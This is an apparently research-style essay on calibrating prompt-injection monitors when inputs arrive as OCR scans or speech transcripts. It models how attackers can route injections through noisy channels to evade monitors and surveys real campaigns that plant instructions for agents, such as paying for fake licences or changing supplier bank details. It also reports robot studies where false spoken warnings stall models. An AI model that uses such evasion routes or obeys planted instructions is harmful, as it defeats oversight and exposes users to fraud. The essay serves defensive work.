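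The next table applies the two groups' rates from Koenecke and colleagues to the running example. It shows how many of 10,000 honest callers in each group the monitor would flag on garbled calls.

| Rule for garbled calls | Black speakers (23% garbled) | White speakers (1.6% garbled) |
|---|---|---|
| A likelihood ratio of 6 for everyone | 276 | 19 |
| A ratio based on the group's expected noise | 41 | 59 |

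Conditioning on expected noise removes most of the inequality and leaves a slight one in the opposite direction. The calculation uses race only because the study reported its results by race. Sorting callers by race would be objectionable, and illegal in many settings. An operator could instead compare each call with the same customer's earlier calls, so that noise would raise suspicion only when it was unusual for that person.

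This works less well for new customers, who have no earlier calls, and for anyone who has just changed phones. The operator also can't measure the noise directly, because a live monitor has no correct text to check a transcript against. It has only rough substitutes, such as the recogniser's confidence score.

Noise affects some accents more than others, so the operator also can't add up the average effects of an accent and a bad line. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. An operator who had measured the effect of noise only on Canadian callers would find Indian callers' transcripts unexpectedly bad and become suspicious of them.

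Expectations about noise also go out of date when the operator changes recognisers. On one set of sentences, Metzger and colleagues found that the word error rate for Ugandan English speakers with a Nkore accent was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS than with a version of Whisper released before MMS. If an operator switched from that version of Whisper to MMS without measuring the noise again and checking calibration within groups, the monitor would suddenly rate these callers as highly suspicious.

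Even accurate allowances make the monitor worse at catching attacks from noisy sources. With the ratios in the table, it would catch 82% of garbled attacks from the group whose calls are rarely garbled, but only 20% of those from the group whose calls are often garbled. A fraudster impersonating a customer from the second group would therefore be more likely to succeed. Attackers who can choose their channel also have a reason to pick one where the operator expects noise.

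## What changes when attackers can choose the channel?

With the thresholds that were best for accidental noise, an attack gets past the monitor 25% of the time as typed text and 91% of the time as a transcript. Attackers who notice the difference will start sending scans and voicemails. Attacks will then make up a larger share of transcripts, so a high threshold for transcripts will no longer make sense. If all the attackers in the running example switch, the best threshold for transcripts drops from 3.63 to 1.42, well below the 2.33 for typed text.

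### What an attack is worth on each channel

An attacker can estimate the value of sending an attack by a particular channel as

$$V = G \times (1 - d) \times w - k$$

where G is the gain from a successful attack, d is the monitor's detection rate on the channel, w is the chance that an attack still works once it has got through, and k is the cost of delivery. A calculating attacker picks the channel with the highest value, or gives up if no value is above zero.

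If an attack costs nothing to send and earns $1,000 whenever it gets through, it is worth $250 as typed text and $913 as a transcript. The attacker will therefore choose the transcript unless it costs at least $663 more to deliver. Even if garbling makes attacks work only 59% as often after OCR, as in the test with Qwen, the transcript is worth $538, which is still more than the typed text.

### All the attacks in a tenth of the traffic

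Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs are transcripts. If attackers spread their 500 attacks evenly, 50 of them are transcripts. If they send the other 450 as transcripts too, the prior odds that a transcript is an attack rise tenfold, from 50:9,950 to 500:9,950. The likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag falls from 11.9 to 1.19, so the operator should flag almost any transcript that looks more like an attack than like a benign input.

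| Attacks sent as transcripts | Base rate on transcripts | Best threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 3.63 | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.96 | 21% | 2% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 2.30 | 40% | 7% |
| 500 | 4.8% | 1.42 | 69% | 22% |

The threshold for transcripts falls below 2.33 once about 194 attacks arrive as transcripts. That happens if only 144 of the 450 typed attacks, about a third, switch to transcripts. The case for being less suspicious of transcripts therefore fails even if most attackers never think about which channel to use.

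An operator who keeps the old thresholds while every attacker switches channels would be better off with no monitor. The monitor would catch 44 attacks and raise about 940 false alarms, nearly all on typed messages, which would no longer include any attacks. Together, the missed attacks and false alarms would be as bad as 8,560 false alarms, compared with 8,350 for letting everything through.

The operator might not notice the switch, either. The monitor catches 342 attacks before it and 44 afterwards, so attacks appear to have fallen by 87%.

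The operator has to choose the thresholds for typed and transcribed messages together, allowing for how attackers will respond. If the operator adjusts only after attackers stop typing, typed messages will look perfectly safe, and an operator following the cost rule would stop flagging them. Attackers would then go back to typing.

### Games in which the defender moves first

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and picks the best response. Here the operator leads by setting thresholds, and the attacker follows by choosing a channel.

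Some of the earliest work on the problem concerned arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line. The other side may tamper with the pool being sampled to make a violation harder to find.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) includes a small case that shows how the inspector should respond. An inspector has one inspection to use over two days. The other side wants to cheat once, can see whether the inspector has come, and loses as much if caught as it would gain by succeeding. The inspector should come on the first day with probability 1/3. Cheating that day then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting leads to a gain only if the inspector came on the first day, so its average gain is also 1/3.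 With any other probability, one of the two options would be better for the cheater. Von Stengel also shows that an inspector can do better by committing to the schedule in advance, an idea that dates back to Maschler (1966).

Announcing the rules can prevent violations altogether. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers an inspector who publicly commits to a false-alarm rate. At a higher rate, fewer violations escape detection, and the inspector's best choice is the lowest rate at which the inspected state gains nothing by cheating.

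Deterrence works there because a state that gets caught is penalized. Someone who sends a malicious scan from a throwaway address usually loses only the cost of sending it. If that cost is 1% of the gain from a successful attack, the monitor would have to catch 99% of attacks on both channels before attackers gave up. At that catch rate, the monitor in the running example would flag 25% of benign typed messages and 86% of benign transcripts. Adjusting thresholds alone is therefore much more likely to move attacks from one channel to the other than to stop them.

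Avenhaus also describes ticket inspections on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. But if inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and there would be no fines. Similarly, a monitor on typed text may catch very little because it has made typing unattractive to attackers, and switching it off would bring them back.

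*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from a statistical hypothesis test of the kind Neyman and Pearson studied and turns it into a game by letting the inspected party manipulate the data. Neyman and Pearson's threshold rule takes the distributions of benign and harmful inputs as given, but an attacker who can choose the channel also chooses which distribution the monitor faces.

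Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a model in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may then alter an input, at a cost, to get it accepted. Rejection is worth −1 to the Contestant and acceptance +1, so altering the input is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. The paper's opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which leads parents to buy books that nobody reads.

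An attacker who photographs a typed message so that a monitor reads it less well is acting like the Contestant in Hardt and colleagues' model, who alters inputs to get them past a classifier. One difference is that the Contestant knows exactly which altered inputs will pass, while someone who sends a blurry scan can only estimate the odds.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. Those costs included the harm a change does to the attack, since removing a malicious link to avoid detection also defeats the purpose of the message. In the attacker's formula above, that loss lowers the chance that the attack still works.

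Researchers disagree about whether an operator needs game theory for this. In *Configuration of Detection Software*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004) compared game theory with decision theory, which assumes that the firm's choices don't affect what fraudsters do. They found that game theory usually led to lower costs, because decision theory often made the detector too strict or too lax. But game theory requires knowing what fraudsters stand to gain and lose, which is harder to estimate than how common fraud is. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* replies that ordinary decision analysis can handle strategic opponents just as well in many settings. Either way, a monitor's operator has to treat the base rate on each channel as dependent on the thresholds.

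### Making both channels equally attractive

The closest published model to the operator's problem is about email. In *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2015), an organisation sets a separate filter threshold for each employee. The attacker then targets the employees with the highest expected damage, which is the chance that a malicious email gets through multiplied by the damage it would do.

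Laszka and colleagues proved that the best thresholds give many employees the same value of that product. If one employee is a more attractive target than the rest, tightening that person's filter reduces the attacker's gain. If an employee is so well protected that no attacker would target them, the filter is blocking legitimate mail for little benefit, and the organisation can relax it. Some employees stay above or below the common value because moving them there would do more harm than good. The organisation then tries different common values and picks the one with the lowest total loss.

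The test used a simulated organisation of 31 people and spam filters trained on two email collections. The strategic thresholds led to lower losses than either of two uniform thresholds, however many people the attacker targeted. The employees, their damage values and the attacker were all invented, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold but doesn't show that real attackers behave this way.

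Channels can take the place of employees in this analysis. In the running example, the two channels are equally attractive to attackers if the monitor catches the same share of attacks on each. The next table is based on two assumptions: attackers can use either channel without expense or effort, and every attack that gets past the monitor succeeds.

| Policy | Threshold, typed | Threshold, transcripts | Attacks caught | False alarms | Total cost |
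|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 2.33 | 3.63 | 44 | 940 | 8,560 |
| Transcript threshold reset after the switch | 2.33 | 1.42 | 343 | 3,110 | 5,730 |
| Equal detection at 75% | 2.33 | 1.19 | 375 | 3,710 | 5,790 |
| Equal detection at 60% | 2.75 | 1.70 | 300 | 1,850 | 5,200 |

Raising detection on transcripts to 75%, the rate for typed text, means flagging 28% of benign transcripts. The best single rate for both channels is about 60%. To reach it, the operator becomes more suspicious of transcripts than under the original policy and less suspicious of typed text. Catching 75% of typed attacks does little good when attackers can send a scan instead, so the operator can raise the threshold for typed text and avoid more than 600 false alarms.

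Even with this policy, the operator loses much more than the 3,580 it would lose if attackers ignored the difference between channels. A small noisy channel can therefore make a good monitor on the main channel much less useful.

The operator could instead make successful attacks by transcript less valuable. With false alarms on transcripts held at 1%, 86% of attacks by transcript get past the monitor, compared with 25% of attacks by typed text. The two channels are equally attractive if a successful attack by transcript gains the attacker 0.25 / 0.86, or about 29%, of what it did before. For example, if a scanned invoice could previously trigger a payment of $10,000, the operator could require a person to approve any invoice above $2,900.

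If the limit reduces the operator's losses in the same proportion, the total cost falls to about 3,090, plus any inconvenience the limit causes. With 9,950 honest senders of transcripts, the limit is better than the 60% policy if it inconveniences each of them less than about a fifth as much as a false alarm would. A supplier may not mind waiting an hour for a large payment, but a caller probably will mind being unable to do anything by phone.

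### Do attackers know the thresholds?

Attackers don't usually know a monitor's thresholds, and an operator may hope to keep them secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models this kind of learning, with a Contestant who never sees the classifier and has to estimate it from data.

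When the gap between channels is large, attackers need very little data to find the weaker one. Someone who tries five attacks on each channel under the old thresholds, and can see which ones work, has a 99% chance of getting more through as transcripts than as typed text. If 31% of attacks got through on one channel and 25% on the other, it would take hundreds of attempts to be confident which channel was weaker. Narrowing the gap therefore makes the remaining difference harder to find. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) mentions changing the thresholds at random in its survey of earlier work. This hides the exact cut-off but not a large difference in average success.

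The operator might also worry about planning for a well-informed attacker and then facing one who knows nothing. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied this problem for airport guards and air marshals. In a large class of such games, the best strategy against an attacker who has watched the guards is also a best response to one who hasn't, so the defender doesn't need to know which it is facing.

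The proof assumes guards that don't raise false alarms, so it doesn't cover monitors, but the running example gives the same result. Suppose attackers can't see the thresholds and send 373 attacks as transcripts and 127 as typed text. Transcripts then carry three quarters of the attacks but only a tenth of the traffic. The best thresholds are 1.70 and 2.75, as in the 60% policy, and no attacker gains by switching channels.

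Korzhyk and colleagues' result often fails when an attacker can attack several targets at once, which an attacker can do here by sending the same instruction as both an email and a scan. If the monitor catches 60% of attacks on each channel and the two outcomes are independent, at least one copy gets through 64% of the time. Equal thresholds don't prevent this, although an operator who compares messages across channels might notice the duplicates.

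### Who can reach the noisy channel, and at what price?

Some attackers can't use transcripts. A company may accept scans only from registered suppliers, or run a phone line that can't reach its payment system. If fewer than a third of the attackers who type their inputs can switch to transcripts, the best threshold for transcripts stays above 2.33. But an operator should count anyone who can get text into the channel as able to switch, including someone who hijacks a supplier's mailbox.

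Delivery costs have a similar effect. If sending an attack as a transcript costs an extra 20% of the gain, the channels are equally attractive when the monitor catches 55% of transcribed attacks and 75% of typed ones. That requires flagging 13% of benign transcripts instead of 28%. If garbling leaves attacks working 59% as often, the channels are equally attractive when the monitor catches 58% of transcribed attacks, which requires flagging 14% of benign transcripts. In both cases the transcript threshold is still below 2.33, so either effect would have to be considerably stronger to restore the original advice.

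Attackers probably need less effort to send text as an image than to deliver it by phone. Anyone who can email a message can attach a picture of it with almost no extra effort. A phone call takes time and reaches one company, although computer voices reduce the work. Operators therefore have more reason to expect attackers to switch to images than to phone calls.

### Planted instructions in web pages and emails

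Attackers already plant instructions for AI systems on public websites. Google searched a public web archive for known patterns of prompt injection, and Gemini and then human reviewers sorted the results. Each monthly snapshot of the archive contains two to three billion pages. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections were unsophisticated, and many looked like pranks or experiments, including some that would have deleted a user's files if an agent had obeyed them.

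Google expects attacks to increase because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, by Help Net Security, reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers already share tools.

The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that aimed at profit. One of them, reported by Mascellino (2026) in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, used a fake page of software documentation to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment with four of them. If visiting agents used those 26 models equally often, the attacker would earn about 46 cents per visit, which is worthwhile only because one page can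 reach many agents at almost no extra cost. Such an attacker has little reason to start making phone calls, even if phone monitors perform badly.

Email attacks are closer to the invoice example. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described an invoice email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add a fake request to change a supplier's payment details. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) also covers a campaign whose sample email came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. Its attachment was password-protected, which Barracuda says creates a blind spot for ordinary email security.

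That campaign is consistent with attackers looking for routes where filters are lenient or can't read the content, but Barracuda didn't say how widespread it was, and the senders may have had other reasons for choosing that format. None of the reports on Google's, Zscaler's or Barracuda's findings shows an attacker choosing a scan or a recording because a monitor reads transcripts badly. However, Google chose to study the web partly because it is easy to observe, and a search for phrases in page text would miss instructions inside images or audio. The lack of such cases is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

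Older evidence from spam is more direct. In the 2000s, spammers moved their text into images because filters couldn't read it there. Images cost very little to send and the message still worked on human readers, so two of the conditions for switching were clearly met. Both also hold for scans sent to an agent that reads page images, although current models obey commands in images less often than commands in text.

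Randomly checking transcripts that the monitor allowed can also show whether attackers have started to switch channels. With the old thresholds and attacks spread evenly, a sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance of containing at least one attack. If all the attackers had switched, it would contain four or five attacks on average.

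## What happens when a model is told that a channel is unreliable?

Many language-model monitors output only a verdict, so operators can't adjust them precisely by moving a numerical threshold. Even when a monitor outputs a confidence, that number depends on how its instructions are worded. Operators therefore often adjust such a monitor by adding a sentence to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before any input. For a phone line, the obvious sentence warns the model that transcripts contain errors and that it shouldn't rely on them. When researchers tested a similar sentence on robots, it prevented most false alarms, but the models then hardly responded to real dangers.

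### False warnings to a household robot

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a language model. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as fetching an object, stopping or alerting a person.

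The researchers inserted short safety warnings into the transcript when nothing was wrong. A real attacker could do this with a cheap hidden loudspeaker. The attacker wouldn't need to persuade the model to do anything forbidden, because a robot is supposed to stop when someone shouts a warning. This attacker therefore benefits from a false alarm, rather than from a monitor failing to notice a malicious instruction.

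Steinberg and Gal tested four models that take both images and text (Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B), each with seven system prompts. The table shows averages over the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts cases where the robot alerted a person for no reason, or acknowledged the warning instead of doing its task.

| Instruction about audio | False stops | Any disruption |
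|---|---|---|
| None (audio trusted) | 67.6% | 72% |
| Accept only the registered speaker's voice | 57.8% | 70% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 30.6% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 41% |
| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 41% |

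The instruction to distrust audio warned the model that transcripts "often contain noise, hallucinations, and false transcriptions" and told it not to act on any command or warning in them. False stops fell by 56 percentage points, but disruption fell by only 31.

### Stalling instead of stopping

The averages hide large differences between models. The next table compares the prompt that trusted audio with the one that distrusted it.

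| Model | False stops, trust → distrust | Any disruption, trust → distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71% → 5% | 77% → 5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70% → 2% | 70% → 27% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45% → 30% | 45% → 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% → 10% | 96% → 98% |

The instruction worked as intended on Gemini. Qwen mostly stopped freezing, but in 88% of trials it used up its turn replying that it had noted the warning and would not act on it. Qwen was also disrupted about two thirds of the time with the same prompt and no false warning, so the false warnings don't explain all of this behaviour. Steinberg and Gal attribute such behaviour to the defensive prompts.

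A monitor could fail in a similar way. If it were told that transcripts are unreliable, it might block fewer calls but send more to a person with a note about possible transcription errors. An operator who counted only blocked calls would think the false alarms had gone away.

### Genuine warnings

When told to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. GPT-5-Nano, which made the fewest false stops with that prompt, responded to 0.6%. It is unclear how much of this the instruction caused, because Steinberg and Gal's tables don't include the matching rate for the prompt to trust audio. Across all seven prompts, false warnings that described a hazard without ordering a stop led to a stop only 2% to 11% of the time, so the models may have been bad at responding to hazards even without the instruction.

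The trade-off is hard to avoid because a false warning can use the same words as a genuine one. The words then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so an instruction about the words alone can change how often the model stops but can't make it stop at the right times. To tell the warnings apart, the model needs other evidence, such as the camera picture. The instruction to check the camera reduced false stops in three models but raised them in InternVL from 45% to 71%. The camera also can't rule out a fault inside a machine, and a false warning of such a fault was more effective than warnings about hazards that would have been visible.

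Different warnings were more persuasive together than alone, even though one loudspeaker can play them all. In a separate test, one warning stopped the robot 61.8% of the time on average. Playing the same warning twice had slightly less effect (56.5%), but two different warnings stopped it 82.5% of the time and three stopped it 90.8%. In their written reasoning, the models often treated different warnings as confirming each other. FuzzyOcr double-counted evidence in a similar way. An attacker could also use this against the prompt with the fewest false stops, by playing the three warnings it requires.

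All of these tests took place in simulation, with models that developers have since improved on. A newer model may be better at following an instruction to distrust audio, but if it is told to ignore every spoken warning, following that instruction more reliably will make it miss more genuine warnings.

### Checking a voice without hearing it

Telling the models to accept only the registered speaker reduced false stops only from 67.6% to 57.8%, and in two of them, Qwen and InternVL, false stops increased. The models could not follow the instruction, because a transcript contains the words and not the voice. Software with access to the recording would need to identify the speaker and pass the result to the model.

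Steinberg and Gal simulated this as one of three ways of routing the audio. In the simplest, the operator's speech and everyone else's arrived in one stream of transcripts. In the second, the transcripts carried labels, as if separate software had recognised the speakers. These labels marked the operator as verified and the source of the warning as unknown. In the third, the operator typed, and only the surrounding speech was transcribed. The rates of false stops below are much lower than those above because they include all 15 warnings, many of them weak, and all seven prompts.

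| Model | One audio stream | Speakers labelled | Operator types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

Labels more than halved InternVL's false stops but did not clearly help any of the other models. A label helps only if the model uses it, which is one reason to enforce provenance rules outside the model. Labels might help more if the prompt also told the model to act only on verified speech, but these figures average over prompts that say nothing about speakers. The labels were also always correct, whereas real speaker recognition makes mistakes.

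False stops were rarest when the operator typed. The reason is unclear because Steinberg and Gal give two descriptions of this setup. One puts the false warning in the audio transcript, and the other puts it in the operator's own message.

### Distrusting instructions without ignoring information

The instruction to distrust audio combined a request to take orders only from the operator with a request to disregard what the audio reported. The first concerns authority and the second concerns evidence. A stranger who shouts that a child is behind the robot has no authority over it but may well be right.

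Suppose there is a hazard at one moment in 1,000, and somebody shouts a warning in 60% of those cases. If false warnings occur in 0.5% of ordinary moments, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 120 and raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1% to 11%. An attacker with a loudspeaker might raise the rate of false warnings to 6%. The likelihood ratio then falls to 10 and the chance of a hazard after a warning falls to 1%, which still justifies a look around. Ignoring warnings altogether makes sense only if they are as common without a hazard as with one.

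The distinction matters for the bookkeeping agent when a scanned invoice contains an instruction to pay a new account. An agent that distrusts the scan's instructions doesn't change the account, but it tells someone about the request, which might be fraud or a real change of bank. An agent that ignores the scan's information may pay the old account without telling anyone about the request.

A monitor depends on this distinction even more, because its job is to report what a text contains without obeying it. A monitor told in its prompt that transcripts are unreliable might dismiss a planted instruction as a transcription error. Neither Steinberg and Gal nor the other researchers cited here have tested whether a monitor does this.

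### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, draws the same distinction. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the operator and the user. It should treat instructions in a document, a search result or a tool's output as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly but should take into account that the email contains them.

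How much Claude should trust an input depends on its source. Anthropic thinks it is reasonable for Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and to be more sceptical of unreliable websites. By that standard, a model should doubt account numbers from a speech recogniser that often gets them wrong, without discarding the rest of the transcript.

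The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat file attachments, tool outputs and "multimodal data" (such as images and audio) as untrusted, and any instructions in them as information. The rule depended on who had the right to give instructions, not on how noisy the channel was, so it applied equally to sharp and blurry scans.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged", so the rule about attachments probably survives in some form. The new edition also lists manipulation by third parties as a main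 source of risk, separate from harmful instructions from users and developers.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's new guidance on context tells models to weigh the usefulness of information from files, tool results and earlier conversations against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misunderstood it. When something is unclear or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed, because the new details are a reason to ask but don't authorise a payment.

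These documents describe how developers want models to behave, but models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges, in a line that KIberblick quotes, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the tests by Liu and colleagues, some models obeyed most of the commands planted in a source that the system prompt labeled untrusted.

Anthropic's guidance also says that if a message claims without proof to come from the operator, Claude should be wary when it asks for fewer restrictions but can be less wary when it asks for more. For example, Claude can comply if such a message asks it not to swear. This is sensible when caution has almost no downside and the user could have asked for it anyway. The false warnings to the robot also asked for caution, but in that case caution stopped the work. An operator can't treat unverified requests for caution as harmless when stopping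 does serious harm.

### When the sound should change the decision

The robots gave false spoken warnings too much weight. Voice agents often make the opposite mistake, carrying out a routine request when something else on the recording should have made them pause. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested this with VoxParity, a benchmark of 183 scenarios from 14 sectors such as banking and healthcare. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same across recordings, but a change in the sound changes what the agent should do. A customer might agree to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, or noise might cover the name of a drug the agent is about to confirm.

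In September 2026, Mangla ran 28 voice systems from 11 companies on the scenarios. All 28 more often carried out the routine request on calls that needed caution than over-reacted to ordinary calls.

| Who or what chose the action | Carried out the routine request when the audio called for caution | Over-reacted to ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 voice systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading voice systems | 34% | 18% |
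| 23 of the systems, given a transcript instead of audio | 54% | 13% |
| A text model reading Whisper's transcripts | 58% | 15% |
| About 20 volunteers | 18% | 21% |

The volunteers are only a rough comparison, because Mangla told them that the voice mattered but didn't show them the rules that the systems received in some scenarios. Most of the recordings also used one synthetic voice. Still, Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of the 36 second voices, such as someone coaching the caller, and 11 of the 13 background sounds. A monitor that reads only the transcripts can't act on this missing evidence, whatever instructions it is given.

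Even systems that detected the evidence often failed to use it. All four leading systems identified the medical monitor when asked about the sound, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway. Mangla estimates that recognising every sound would raise these systems' scores by only 4 percentage points on calls with a relevant sound, while always choosing the right action would raise them by 28.

### Specific rules work better than general suspicion

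Mangla added a written rule to each scenario that lacked one. Each rule gave the normal action and the action to take if the caller sounded a certain way. Adding these rules raised the share of correct actions by 17 percentage points in both models tested. A general instruction to pay attention to the voice helped much less than describing the voice to the model.

Across the whole benchmark, even when the scenario stated its rule, systems took the routine action on 40% of calls that needed caution, compared with 43% when it didn't. The scenarios with and without rules differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a test that adds a rule to the same scenario.

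A text-only model also did far better when it received a sentence describing how the call sounded. With that description and an exact transcript, it chose the right action on 76% of calls with a relevant sound, compared with 34% when it had only Whisper's transcripts. The best voice system without help reached 57%. The descriptions came from the scripts that Mangla used to generate the recordings, so software that had to infer them from the audio would do worse.

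For a monitor on a phone line, the equivalent would be a note that there was noise over the account name, and a rule to have the caller repeat any unclear payment detail before any money is transferred. The monitor would still treat the rest of the transcript as evidence, which it would not do if the prompt called the whole channel unreliable.

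## How is calibration by source tested, and what have the tests found?

An operator who rewrites a monitor's instructions or moves its threshold can only tell whether the change worked by testing it on each channel. Most published tests move a monitor from one kind of written text to another, such as from curated prompts to real users' prompts. Even between written sources, a threshold chosen on one often fails badly on another. No research paper appears to have calibrated a prompt-injection detector separately on real OCR or speech transcripts, so the evidence about transcripts is indirect.

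### A good average can hide a bad channel

The usual measure of whether a monitor's probabilities are right is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts inputs into bins by score, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of inputs in it that were attacks. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\right|$$

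Here n is the number of inputs, n_b the number in bin b, p̄_b their average score and ȳ_b the share that were attacks. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability p given to an input and the outcome y, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 inputs a probability of 0.8, and 900 of them are typed messages:

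| Inputs scored 0.8 | Number | Attacks | Share that are attacks | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 900 | 747 | 83% | 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Transcripts | 100 | 53 | 53% | 0.27 | 0.322 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |

The pooled ECE is perfect because the small error on typed messages cancels the large one on transcripts. An operator who trusted it and blocked every input that scored 0.8 would be wrong about nearly half of the transcripts.

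Both measures also make a useless monitor look good when attacks are rare. In the running example, a monitor that gives every input a probability of 0.5% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.005, yet it can't tell attacks from benign inputs. Biswas (2026) proved in *Confidently Wrong* that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses add at most m/N to the pooled ECE. Missing all 500 attacks among 100,000 inputs would therefore add at most 0.005.

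Biswas found a case of this with Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta. The 86-million-parameter version had a pooled ECE of 0.062 on 838 documents, 60 of which contained planted scams or misinformation. On the attacks alone, its ECE was 0.907. Because so few documents contained attacks, a program that scored every document 0 would have had a pooled ECE of 0.072, almost as good as Prompt-Guard-2's.

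The monitor that gives every input a 0.5% probability of being an attack is well calibrated, but its error on attacks alone is 0.995. A high error on attacks shows that a detector gives them low probabilities, which matters, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are wrong. An operator needs the ECE for each channel and, separately, the detection and false-alarm rates.

Content moderation has the same problem. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, with half the items harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE, at 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of them but flagged 85% of the harmless items. All five models are small and fairly old.

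### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of transcription errors, a tester needs each message in two versions, the correct text and a real transcript. If the typed attacks come from one collection and the spoken ones from another, a difference in detection may come from differences between the attacks. Shapira and colleagues used paired versions for other language tasks, and repaired one type of error at a time, such as wrong nouns or names. A tester could do the same with a monitor to learn which errors hide attacks.

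The tester sets a threshold on clean text, then applies it unchanged to the transcripts, separately for each channel and noise level. Resetting the threshold on benign transcripts then shows how much of the added error a new threshold can correct. In the running example, resetting it cuts false alarms from 6.4% to 1%, but detection also falls, from 39% to 14%, compared with 75% on typed text. Resetting the threshold can't recover the lost detection because the scores of attacks and benign transcripts now overlap too much.

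Many papers instead report the AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. It covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. In the running example, the AUROC falls only from 0.98 to 0.81, while detection falls from 75% to 14%. In the tests reported in *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), the AUROC ranked two detectors in the wrong order for practical use. Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, 0.874 against 0.765, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught 13% of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20%.

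Testers should not choose the threshold on the same data they use to report results. Jacob and colleagues chose it on their evaluation data and say that they should have used a validation set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests injection detectors on several sources of text, also chose its 1% threshold on its benign evaluation inputs, and notes that this favours the detectors.

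The effect of an input's length can be mistaken for an effect of its channel. Some detectors split a document into windows and flag it if any window scores too high. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of a false alarm. Similarly, a phone monitor that checks each turn and wrongly flags 1% of them will interrupt 18% of benign 20-turn calls, if its mistakes are independent. To interrupt only 1% of those calls, it could wrongly flag only about one turn in 2,000.

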